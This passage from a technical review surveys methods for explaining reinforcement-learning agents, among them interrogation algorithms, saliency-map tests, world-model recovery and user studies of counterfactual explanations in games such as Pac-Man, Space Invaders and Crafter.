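In these examples, a person had to think of every hypothesis and design every experiment. An algorithm can do much of this work if the person fixes the form of the answer in advance. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) introduced such an algorithm for agent interrogation, and *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) analysed the causal models it produces. The algorithm describes each action by its preconditions, the facts that must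 hold before the agent can perform it, and its effects, the facts it changes. The user supplies the vocabulary for these facts, such as "the truck is at this location". The agent needs only a list of its actions and a simulator to run them in.

A plan outcome query consists of a starting state and a plan. For example, the truck is at location 1, and the plan is to drive to location 2 and then to location 3. The answer is the number of steps the agent completed and the state it ended in.

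The algorithm has to choose its queries well, because even two actions and five facts allow about 280 million models. It considers one possible precondition or effect at a time. A precondition may require a fact to be true, require it to be false, or not involve it. The algorithm finds a plan for which two of these possibilities predict different outcomes, then discards whichever the agent's answer contradicts. Each rejection also removes every more detailed model that contains the same mistake.

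Verma and Srivastava also consider asking the agent which precondition made a plan fail. Two such queries per action would be enough, but an agent that doesn't already know an action's preconditions might have to try the action in every state to answer one.

Changing the starting state reveals an action's preconditions, and forcing the action reveals its effects. For example, if a delivery truck has only ever set out from blue locations, a method that learns from recorded trips may produce a model in which the truck can leave only from a blue location. The interrogation algorithm can test this by starting the truck at a location that isn't blue.

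The learned model is sound if every causal relation in it also holds in the agent's true model, and complete if it includes all of the true model's causal relations. The false rule about blue locations would make it unsound, and a missing precondition would make it incomplete. Verma and Srivastava prove that the algorithm's models are sound and complete if the setting is deterministic, unchanging and fully observable and the user's vocabulary can express the true model. In their tests, the number of queries ranged from 17 for a planning problem with three actions to 535 for one with ten. The algorithm also recovered the correct model for a Sokoban simulator that output its states as images, after 201 queries on average.

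Preconditions and effects describe what an agent can do but not why it chooses to do it, so two Sokoban agents with opposite goals would give the same answers. The method could still be informative about a world-model agent. Verma and colleagues suggest that an agent with a reliable lookahead model could answer from that model, without an external simulator. For Dreamer, a researcher would encode a starting scene, run the world model forward under the plan and decode the result. Any difference from the real simulator's answers would reveal a mistaken belief, such as that red doors explode. The method's guarantees would not carry over directly, because Dreamer's rollouts are random.

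### Testing claims based on saliency maps

Researchers often explain an agent's choices with a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that relied on such maps. Forty of the claims were explanations of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

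Atrey and her coauthors then formed three hypotheses from the saliency maps of agents they had trained. They tested the hypotheses in versions of the Atari games Breakout and Amidar that let a researcher set the state of the game, and the tests supported none of them.

In Breakout, a tunnel through the bricks was highly salient, but how salient depended on its location. The saliency weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. The high saliency fits the popular idea that agents learn to aim at such tunnels, but that idea also predicts that the saliency would follow the tunnel when the bricks moved sideways.

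In Amidar, where the player covers a grid of passages while avoiding enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Different changes to the displayed score lowered the agent's reward by different amounts, but saliency varied over time in nearly the same way for each change. The agent was evidently sensitive to the score, but the saliency maps did not show how much each change would lower its reward.

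The third hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

These tests do not show how many of the 46 published claims are false, because Atrey and colleagues did not test those claims. The enemy experiment measured saliency rather than the agent's actions. It shows that the maps are a poor guide to whether the agent responds to an enemy's distance, but the agent may still avoid nearby enemies.

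Atrey and colleagues prefer changing the game's state to changing its pixels, because blurring or masking part of a frame can create an image the game would never produce. But moving the player to test one enemy's influence also changes the player's distance to every other enemy. They call this a "fat-hand" intervention, which is the same problem as low selectivity in a latent edit. They also warn that repeated interventions would not work well on recurrent agents, because these agents can remember earlier interventions. For an RSSM, the researcher would therefore have to restore the memory $h$ before each test.

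### Defining an agent by how it adapts

The experiments so far change a situation. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, also change the rules that connect actions to outcomes. In their example, a mouse on ice can step left or right. It moves as intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way, and there is cheese on the right with probability 0.9. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese with probability

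$$
0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,
$$

compared with 0.30 for stepping left. If the ice changed so that the mouse usually slipped the opposite way, stepping left would become the better choice, and a mouse that learned of the change would switch. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy in this way if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

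The definition also gives a test for what an agent values. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it valued its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a set of such tests identifies the decisions and goals in a system, but they assume, among other things, that agents respond optimally to every change.

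Under this definition, the mouse must have a chance to learn about the new rules, so a trained network with frozen weights generally does not count as an agent, but the network together with its training process does. Moving an enemy during one episode tests the trained policy, while changing the rules and retraining tests the training process.

A version of the test can be run on a decision-time planner without retraining. A researcher could swap the effects of "left" and "right" in PlaNet's imagined rollouts and see whether PlaNet chooses the opposite action. The same swap would leave Dreamer's choice unchanged.

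### Recovering a transition model from choices

An agent's choices can also reveal what its policy implies about the environment's rules. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, leave the environment alone and change the agent's goal. Suppose we want to know the probability $p$ that a certain action in a certain state leads to state $s'$. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

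- press button X first, and then have at most $k$ of 20 tries of the action lead to $s'$
- press button Y first, and then have more than $k$ of the 20 tries lead to $s'$.

The first button the agent presses shows which outcome its policy treats as more likely. If $p = 0.35$, the chance of at most six successes is 0.42 and the chance of at most seven is 0.60. An optimal agent therefore presses Y when $k$ is six and X when $k$ is seven. We can estimate $p$ from that switch as 7/20, or 0.35.

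For an imperfect agent, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

$$
\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},
$$

where $n$ is the greatest number of consecutive subgoals the agent can handle. The agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. With $p = 0.35$, $\delta = 0.2$ and $n = 100$, the error is at most 0.076.

The theorem assumes a fully observed environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent takes goals as input and chooses deterministically. If the agent is competent only at goals about the next state, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. In an artificial environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

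A Dreamer agent trained for a single reward does not accept goals, so the theorem does not apply to it. Partial observability is less of an obstacle, because *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act randomly and cannot observe the whole state. But the goals in this proof still refer to the true, hidden states. After its first action, the best agent can move at random, and it may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has.

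*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) recovers a transition model from an agent's value estimates for several goals. Four goals were enough in a continuous task with a reaching arm. The method requires access to the agent's value function, so it can't be used on a fully closed agent.

Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem shows the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with one. Their procedure recovers the environment's actual probabilities. To recover the agent's beliefs, including false ones, we would have to assume that its choices are nearly optimal given those beliefs. Nijjer's DreamerV3 agent, which predicted rewards accurately but acted badly, would violate that assumption.

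They also see a risk of circular reasoning in using internal edits to prove that a network has a world model, because expecting the network to behave sensibly after an edit comes close to assuming that it already has a causal world model. This is less of a concern for Dreamer, which has a world model by design. The open question is whether the actor uses what the latent state represents.

### Using altered scenes and latent edits together

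An agent's encoder processes an altered scene as it would any other, so the model itself produces the resulting latent state, and the researcher needs no probe or alignment map. The state can still be off-distribution if the scene is unfamiliar, as scenes with a moved coin were for the CoinRun agents.

The disadvantage of changing the environment is that the whole latent state may change. For example, moving the enemy also moves its shadow, and either could make the agent turn. If the agent doesn't turn, it may have failed to detect the move, or detected it and ignored it. A latent edit can target only the enemy's represented position. It also works on a recording, whereas altering a scene requires controlling the environment, which is often impossible for a robot outside the laboratory.

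The sixth of Déletang and colleagues' questions suggests a way to combine the two. In that experiment, a reward lies behind a door that is sometimes closed, and the room contains a key. One agent always fetches the key when the door is closed but only about half the time when it is open. The other fetches it either way. The effect of the door's state on the reward through the key was 0.234 for the first agent and 0.001 for the second.

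In the maze, the enemy's represented position could take the place of the key. The researcher would alter the scene, edit the represented position, or do both. The probabilities below are invented.

| Enemy in the scene | Enemy's represented position | Probability of stepping left |
|---|---|---|
| right | right, unedited | 0.90 |
| left | left, unedited | 0.10 |
| right | edited to left | 0.25 |
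| left | edited to right | 0.75 |

Here the represented position accounts for most of the effect, since editing it in one direction nearly reproduces the altered scene's result and editing it in the other nearly cancels that result. The rest of the effect may come from the shadow, from a second copy of the position, or from an imperfect edit.

Suppose instead that the edits changed nothing, and the agent still stepped left with probability 0.90 or 0.10 depending on the scene. The agent would be responding to the enemy's move, but not through the part of the state that the researcher edited. If the edit changed the action but moving the real enemy did not, the encoder might have missed the move. A probe on the unedited state from the altered scene could help check this. If that state encodes the enemy's new position, the edit probably changed the action through something other than the enemy's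 position, such as a hidden pathway.

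## Studies of whether counterfactual explanations help people

Even if experiments show that the maze agent stepped left because of an enemy on the right, that explanation may be of little use to the person who asked for it. A counterfactual explanation, a common way to present such a finding, shows a situation in which the agent would have acted differently, such as the same maze without the enemy. Researchers have tested counterfactual and related explanations on people, mostly in simple games. Some researchers measured whether participants could predict an agent's actions or recognise its goal, and others measured whether participants could find a fault. Most also asked how satisfied the participants were, and the answers do not always agree with the other measurements.

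### Finding a fault

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, generated altered frames of the Atari game Space Invaders. Their agent has no world model. It compresses the screen into a vector $z$ of 256 numbers, from which its last layer computes a probability for each action. To explain why the agent did not take action $a'$, they first search for a similar vector that makes $a'$ likely:

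$$
z_w^* = \arg\min_{z_w} \Bigl\{ \lVert z_w - E_w(z) \rVert^2 + \log\bigl(1 - \pi(D_w(z_w), a')\bigr) \Bigr\} .
$$

Here $E_w$ and $D_w$ translate between $z$ and a better-behaved space of 128 numbers, and $\pi$ gives the probability of an action. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as $a'$ becomes more likely.

A separate encoder summarises the original frame in 16 numbers, and training penalises it for keeping information that would reveal the agent's action. A generator then draws a new frame from this summary and the action probabilities that the search produced. Since the summary contains little information about the action, the generator has to rely on the probabilities, so changing them changes the frame.

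Thirty people rated the realism of frames on a scale of 1 to 6. Real frames averaged 4.97, generated ones 4.00, and frames from a simplified version of the method 1.93.

In the main study, 60 people tried to tell which of two agents was faulty. Olson and colleagues had hidden the player's ship from the faulty agent throughout its training, but it still scored about as well as the other. Participants watched each agent play a game and guessed which was faulty. They then studied 20 explanations, each with an original frame, an altered frame and highlighted differences, and noted which objects each agent seemed to pay attention to. After seeing a chart of their answers, they guessed again.

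Half of them received generated frames. The other half received real frames chosen from a recording of 25 million. In each chosen frame, the agent took a different action and $z$ was as close as possible to the original.

| Explanation | Found the faulty agent, before | Found it, after | Named the exact fault, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Real frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

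Nobody had named the exact fault beforehand, and guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Both groups did the same exercise, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the improvement with generated frames. The real frames often differed from the originals in many ways, and some hid the fault by showing the ship in a new place. In the generated frames for the faulty agent, the ship never moved, so participants could find the fault by noticing what stayed the same.

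*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people look for faults by searching existing recordings, without generating new ones. Users choose from menus how a clip should start and end, and can add a condition on what happens in between. The system turns these choices into a temporal logic formula and finds the clips that match it. In a first study, 40 people with no training in logic answered six multiple-choice questions about such queries. On four of the questions, about 90% of them answered correctly.

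The second study involved 13 graduate students and a simulated car on a motorway. The car drove normally until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen, and after that it tried to hit other cars. The students saw two clips of this, suggested what triggered the change, and then checked their ideas. Eight of them used ASQ-IT, and five used HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that selects clips of important moments for the user.

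The ASQ-IT group's average score, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 1.0 to 1.88 during the checking, while the HIGHLIGHTS group's fell from 2.0 to 1.4. Four of the eight ASQ-IT users named the exact trigger in their final answer, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. These groups are too small to support firm conclusions. The scoring also explains part of the fall, because a first answer could list several triggers and get two points if one was correct, but the final answer had to name only one.

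The participants' methods are more informative than their scores. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had the correct trigger but gave it up for a vaguer one, and several complained that they could not find clips to test their ideas against. ASQ-IT users could ask for clips of cars above another car in the second lane, and then in a different lane. This is roughly the comparison an experimenter would make, but the users were selecting recordings, not changing the situation, so other differences between the clips could still have misled them.

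### Recognising goals and predicting actions

Participants can find a fault like the missing ship just by noticing an object that the agent ignores. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) used a harder task with three Pac-Man agents. One learned from the game's usual points, which are highest for eating blue ghosts. Another received rewards only for eating power pills, and the third only for avoiding death by ghosts.

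Their method sorts recorded frames into groups according to the action the agent chose, then trains a generator to translate a frame from one group to another, much as other networks turn horses into zebras in photographs. The generator is trained to produce frames that look real and that a classifier assigns to the intended action. Training also requires that translating a frame back restores the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The method needs only the agent's choices, not access to its internals.

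For each agent, participants saw five frames with the action it took, then selected up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They earned one point per agent if they selected the right object and no wrong one, for a maximum score of 3.

| Explanation | Participants | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.80 |
| Altered frames, Olson and colleagues' method | 28 | 1.18 |
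| Altered frames, GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

GANterfactual-RL had a clear advantage over no explanation (p = 0.001) and a less clear one over the older method (p = 0.038). Some of the advantage over no explanation may be due to how participants were excluded. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people for each group, then excluded seven from the GANterfactual-RL group and none from the group without explanations. One ground for exclusion was never looking at the explanations, which could apply only to people who were given them. The people who remained in the GANterfactual-RL group may therefore have been more careful on average.

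Understanding the agents' strategies better did not help people choose between the agents. The three groups did about equally well when asked which agent should play on their behalf to score more points or to survive longer. Huber and colleagues suggest that participants also needed to know more about Pac-Man. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can score many points by eating blue ghosts.

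Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, object to this kind of explanation because a state can look similar to the current one and still be hard or impossible to reach. RACCER uses a simulator to search for a sequence of actions $A$ that leads from the current state $x$ to a state $x'$ where the agent would take the desired action $a'$. It minimises a weighted sum of

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{reachability:}\quad & R = \text{number of actions in } A \\
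\text{fidelity:}\quad & F = 1 - \prod_{a \in A} P(\text{agent chooses } a) \\
\text{stochastic certainty:}\quad & S = 1 - P(\text{agent chooses } a' \text{ in } x') .
\end{aligned}
$$

Lower values are better for all of them, so the search favors a nearby state that the agent might well reach by itself, and in which it would still take $a'$ even if chance events changed the scene on the way.

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in a 5 × 5 grid world. The agent has to shoot a dragon. Trees and walls can block the shot, and they can grow back after the agent chops them down. Participants studied ten states with explanations, then predicted the agent's action in ten others without any. The 63 people who had seen RACCER's explanations were right 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the 58 who had seen GANterfactual-RL's (p = 0.0185).

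Predicting actions in new states is a good measure of understanding, because participants have to apply what they learned. But this study had no group without explanations, and everyone saw what the agent did in the ten practice states, so we don't know how much either kind of explanation added. GANterfactual-RL was also at a disadvantage because it was designed for images.

The participants studied two agents, one that avoided the penalty for chopping through walls and one that took the quickest route. When asked which agent suited a given preference, people who had seen RACCER's explanations chose correctly 53.2% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the other participants. The difference was not significant, and guessing would give 50%.

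RACCER's restriction to reachable states also makes its explanations less specific. A state several steps later usually differs from the current one in the agent's position and in other ways. If the maze agent steps left now but would step right three squares further on, we can't tell whether the enemy or the agent's new position caused the change. These explanations are more useful for learning how to get the agent to act differently than for learning why it acted as it did.

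In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) describe RACCER-Rewind, a variant of RACCER that changes the agent's past actions to find a different present state. They tested it with automatic metrics in a simulated bike-sharing system. All the states produced by RACCER and its variants obeyed basic constraints, such as no station holding more bikes than it has room for, compared with 82% of those from GANterfactual-RL.

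*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) uses diagrams instead of altered scenes to explain an agent that plays MicroRTS, a strategy game in which each side builds and commands many units. The variables in each diagram are the numbers of units of each type. A regression model fitted to recorded games estimates how a change in one number would affect another, and an arrow connects the two if that effect is reliably above or below zero. A local causal model shows the arrows for one moment of play. For example, more barracks may lead to more ranged units, which lead to fewer heavy units on the enemy's side.

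In a study by Zhang and colleagues, eight experienced players of strategy games predicted what would happen a few steps later. All eight answers were correct when the players had local causal models, but only four of eight were correct when they had SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Players could look back at earlier states only in the SHAP condition, so this difference did not favour the causal models. Zhang and colleagues treat the study as exploratory, and eight answers per condition is very few.

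They also describe their diagrams as surrogates for the agent's behaviour, not reconstructions of its internal reasoning. The arrows come from recorded games without interventions, so they are causal only if the recorded variables include everything that affects both ends of an arrow.

### A world model that runs backwards

None of the agents above has a world model. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) come closest to studying latent edits in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, because their agent is a DreamerV3, which has a world model. They also trained a second world model on the same experience in reverse order, so that it predicts the previous state from the next state and the action between them.

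The user asks for an explanation by naming the action they expected. The ordinary world model can predict where that action would have led, and the reverse model then generates a picture of an earlier situation from which the action could have led there. The picture is meant to show what the world should have looked like for the agent to take that action.

The agents had to make coffee in a modified version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, using invented recipes with ingredients such as lava. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in a single layout, then removed, moved or blocked an object so that the agent failed. Seventy participants watched videos of four failures and four snapshots from each. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture as an explanation, while the other 33 received no explanation. To name the cause of each failure, participants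 chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| What the experimenters changed | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
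| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

People with the pictures were also more satisfied, trusted the system more and reported a lower mental workload. They took about as long as the others, roughly three and a half minutes per failure.

These gains are large and appear in every scenario, but it is less clear that the participants learned anything about the agent. Each agent had experienced only one layout, and the reverse model learned from the same data, so its pictures should tend to show the kitchen before the change. Participants could then find the cause by comparing the picture with the snapshot. A frame from an old training video might have worked just as well, even though it would not explain how the agent chooses. A control group shown such frames would have tested this.

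There is also a gap between what the reverse model learns and what the explanation needs. By Bayes' rule, the distribution it learns from recorded data is

$$
P(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t) \;\propto\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\;\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\;d(s_t),
$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that collected the data and $d(s_t)$ is how often each state occurs in them. A state in which the agent often takes the action does get more weight, through $\pi$. But a common state can outweigh it. Suppose the agent takes the action 95% of the time in a rare state and 5% of the time in a state that is 50 times as common, and the action leads to the same place from both. The reverse model will favour the common state by 2.5 to 0.95, although the agent would almost never take the expected action there. The data also include the choices of earlier, less trained versions of the agent.

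Singh and colleagues report no test of whether their agents would take the expected action in the generated situations. A researcher could test this fairly simply by passing the generated picture through the agent's own encoder, with a memory $h$ from a matching history, and reading the actor's probabilities. Singh and colleagues also suggest that users could learn to control an agent by changing its surroundings, but they did not ask participants to try this.

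### Understanding and satisfaction

In the coffee experiment, participants with explanations did better and were more satisfied. In the Pac-Man experiment, people who saw frames from Olson and colleagues' method scored higher than people with no explanation but were less satisfied, with an average rating of 3.20 out of 5 compared with 3.77.

The participants given GANterfactual-RL explanations did best, but they were no more satisfied than the control group. Huber and colleagues had predicted that they would be more satisfied and used a one-sided test, which gave p = 0.996. A value so close to 1 means that the difference was clearly in the opposite direction, with the control group more satisfied. Some participants complained about visual artefacts, and Huber and colleagues suggest that interpreting the pictures took extra effort.

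Participants found RACCER's explanations more useful, detailed and complete than GANterfactual-RL's, but not significantly more trustworthy, reliable or actionable. Users of ASQ-IT were more satisfied than users of HIGHLIGHTS. Most ASQ-IT users adjusted their confidence sensibly as they checked their ideas, but one became more confident in an answer that was only partly right.

Higher trust is harder to interpret than higher satisfaction. The agents in the coffee experiment were brittle by design, and participants had just watched four failures. The added trust may be justified if the pictures made people trust the reports about those failures, but probably not if they made people trust the agents. A better measure would be whether people relied on an agent where it succeeds but not where it fails. The task of choosing between Pac-Man agents was an attempt at this, and explanations did not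 help people with it.

### Explanations that help without being accurate

An altered frame is an accurate counterfactual explanation only if the agent would take the intended action in the situation the frame shows. Huber and colleagues checked this by feeding altered frames back to the agents, including the two Space Invaders agents that Olson and colleagues had trained. The last column of the table gives the rate expected if the agent chose actions at random.

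| Agent | Olson and colleagues' method | GANterfactual-RL | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, usual points | 28% | 59% | 20% |
| Pac-Man, power pills | 20% | 49% | 20% |
| Pac-Man, avoids ghosts | 20% | 46% | 20% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% | 17% |
| Space Invaders, faulty | 17% | 53% | 17% |

For four of the five agents, frames from the older method produced the intended action about as often as chance would. The test may be slightly unfair to both methods, because the agents take four successive frames as input and Huber and colleagues repeated the altered frame four times, so the agents received a motionless scene. Even so, most of the frames that helped 90% of participants find the faulty agent probably did not accurately explain individual choices.

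The frames could still help because the task did not depend on their accuracy. The generator had learned which parts of the screen vary with the agent's choices, and the hidden ship was not one of them. Participants could pick up this pattern from ten frames even if the agent would have taken the stated action in only two of them. People learned little from the real frames, although the agent had taken the other action in those situations (apart from some random exploratory moves). Huber and colleagues had predicted that the older method's inaccurate frames would mislead people in the Pac-Man study and leave them worse off than with no explanation, but those participants did better than people given no explanation.

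People's own ratings may not reveal the problem. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactual explanations of classifiers that work on tables of data. An explanation might list the changes that would switch a mushroom's label from "poisonous" to "edible". Participants rated how understandable, plausible, detailed and satisfying each explanation was, and the researchers compared these ratings with seven automatic metrics.

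Over all 85 explanations, only one metric correlated significantly with the combined rating (r = 0.307). It measures how much closer the altered example lies to its new class than to any other. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size. One of those six metrics, completeness, is the closest of the seven to a measure of faithfulness, because it measures how far the explanation changes the features that matter most to the classifier. Completeness correlated with ratings for a classifier of obesity levels, but not reliably for the other two classifiers. Combining metrics did not help much, since most models that predicted the ratings from several metrics did worse than always guessing the average.

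The paper describes a rating scale on which 1 is the most favourable answer and does not mention reversing it, so the strength of these correlations is more reliable than their direction. The study also used classifiers, and an agent's choices may be harder or easier to judge. It shows that ratings are a poor guide to most of the properties researchers compute, but it could not test whether people notice when an explanation is false, because all 85 explanations did change the classifier's decision.

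### Why these results do not validate latent edits

Most of these methods don't edit the agent's own latent state. GANterfactual-RL, RACCER, CausalXRL and ASQ-IT work from the agent's observations and choices. *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues, 2022) edits the latent vector of a separate autoencoder, trained on the agent's observations and on outcomes such as its estimated value. The method changes the vector until the autoencoder's predictor outputs a different outcome, then decodes the vector into a new scene. If the predictor is wrong about the agent, the explanation will be wrong too, and checking it with the same predictor won't expose the error. Alam's experiment on VideoMAE had the same weakness, because the same probe was used to make the edit and to score it.

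Olson and colleagues start from the agent's own vector $z$, but participants see images from a separate generator. In Singh and colleagues' method, the generated state never reaches the actor. A good result with users therefore shows that the images convey something useful for the task. It does not show whether an edit to $(h_t, z_t)$ would move only the enemy, keep the state within the model's normal range, and change the action for the reason the explanation gives.

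A sound latent edit may also be difficult to show to people. Suppose the maze agent remembers an enemy that has gone behind a wall, and a researcher removes the enemy from its memory. The agent now steps right, as the explanation predicts. But Dreamer's decoder draws only the current view, and the enemy was already hidden, so the pictures before and after the edit could look the same. The researcher would have to show a longer imagined rollout or describe the change in words, and either could introduce errors that were not in the edit.

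None of these studies gave participants a deliberately false explanation, which would be the most direct way to separate persuasiveness from accuracy. The lava task would suit such a study. Researchers would first use latent edits and altered levels to find moments when the agent turns aside because of lava and ignores a nearby box. One group of participants would then see the scene with the lava removed, a second would see an equally realistic scene with the box removed, and a third would see neither. Both pictures would have a caption saying that the agent would have gone straight on. Everyone would rate their satisfaction and predict the agent's path in new levels, some with only lava in the way and some with only a box beside the path. If the false explanation satisfied people as much as the true one but made their predictions worse, satisfaction would not be a reliable sign that an explanation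 is true.
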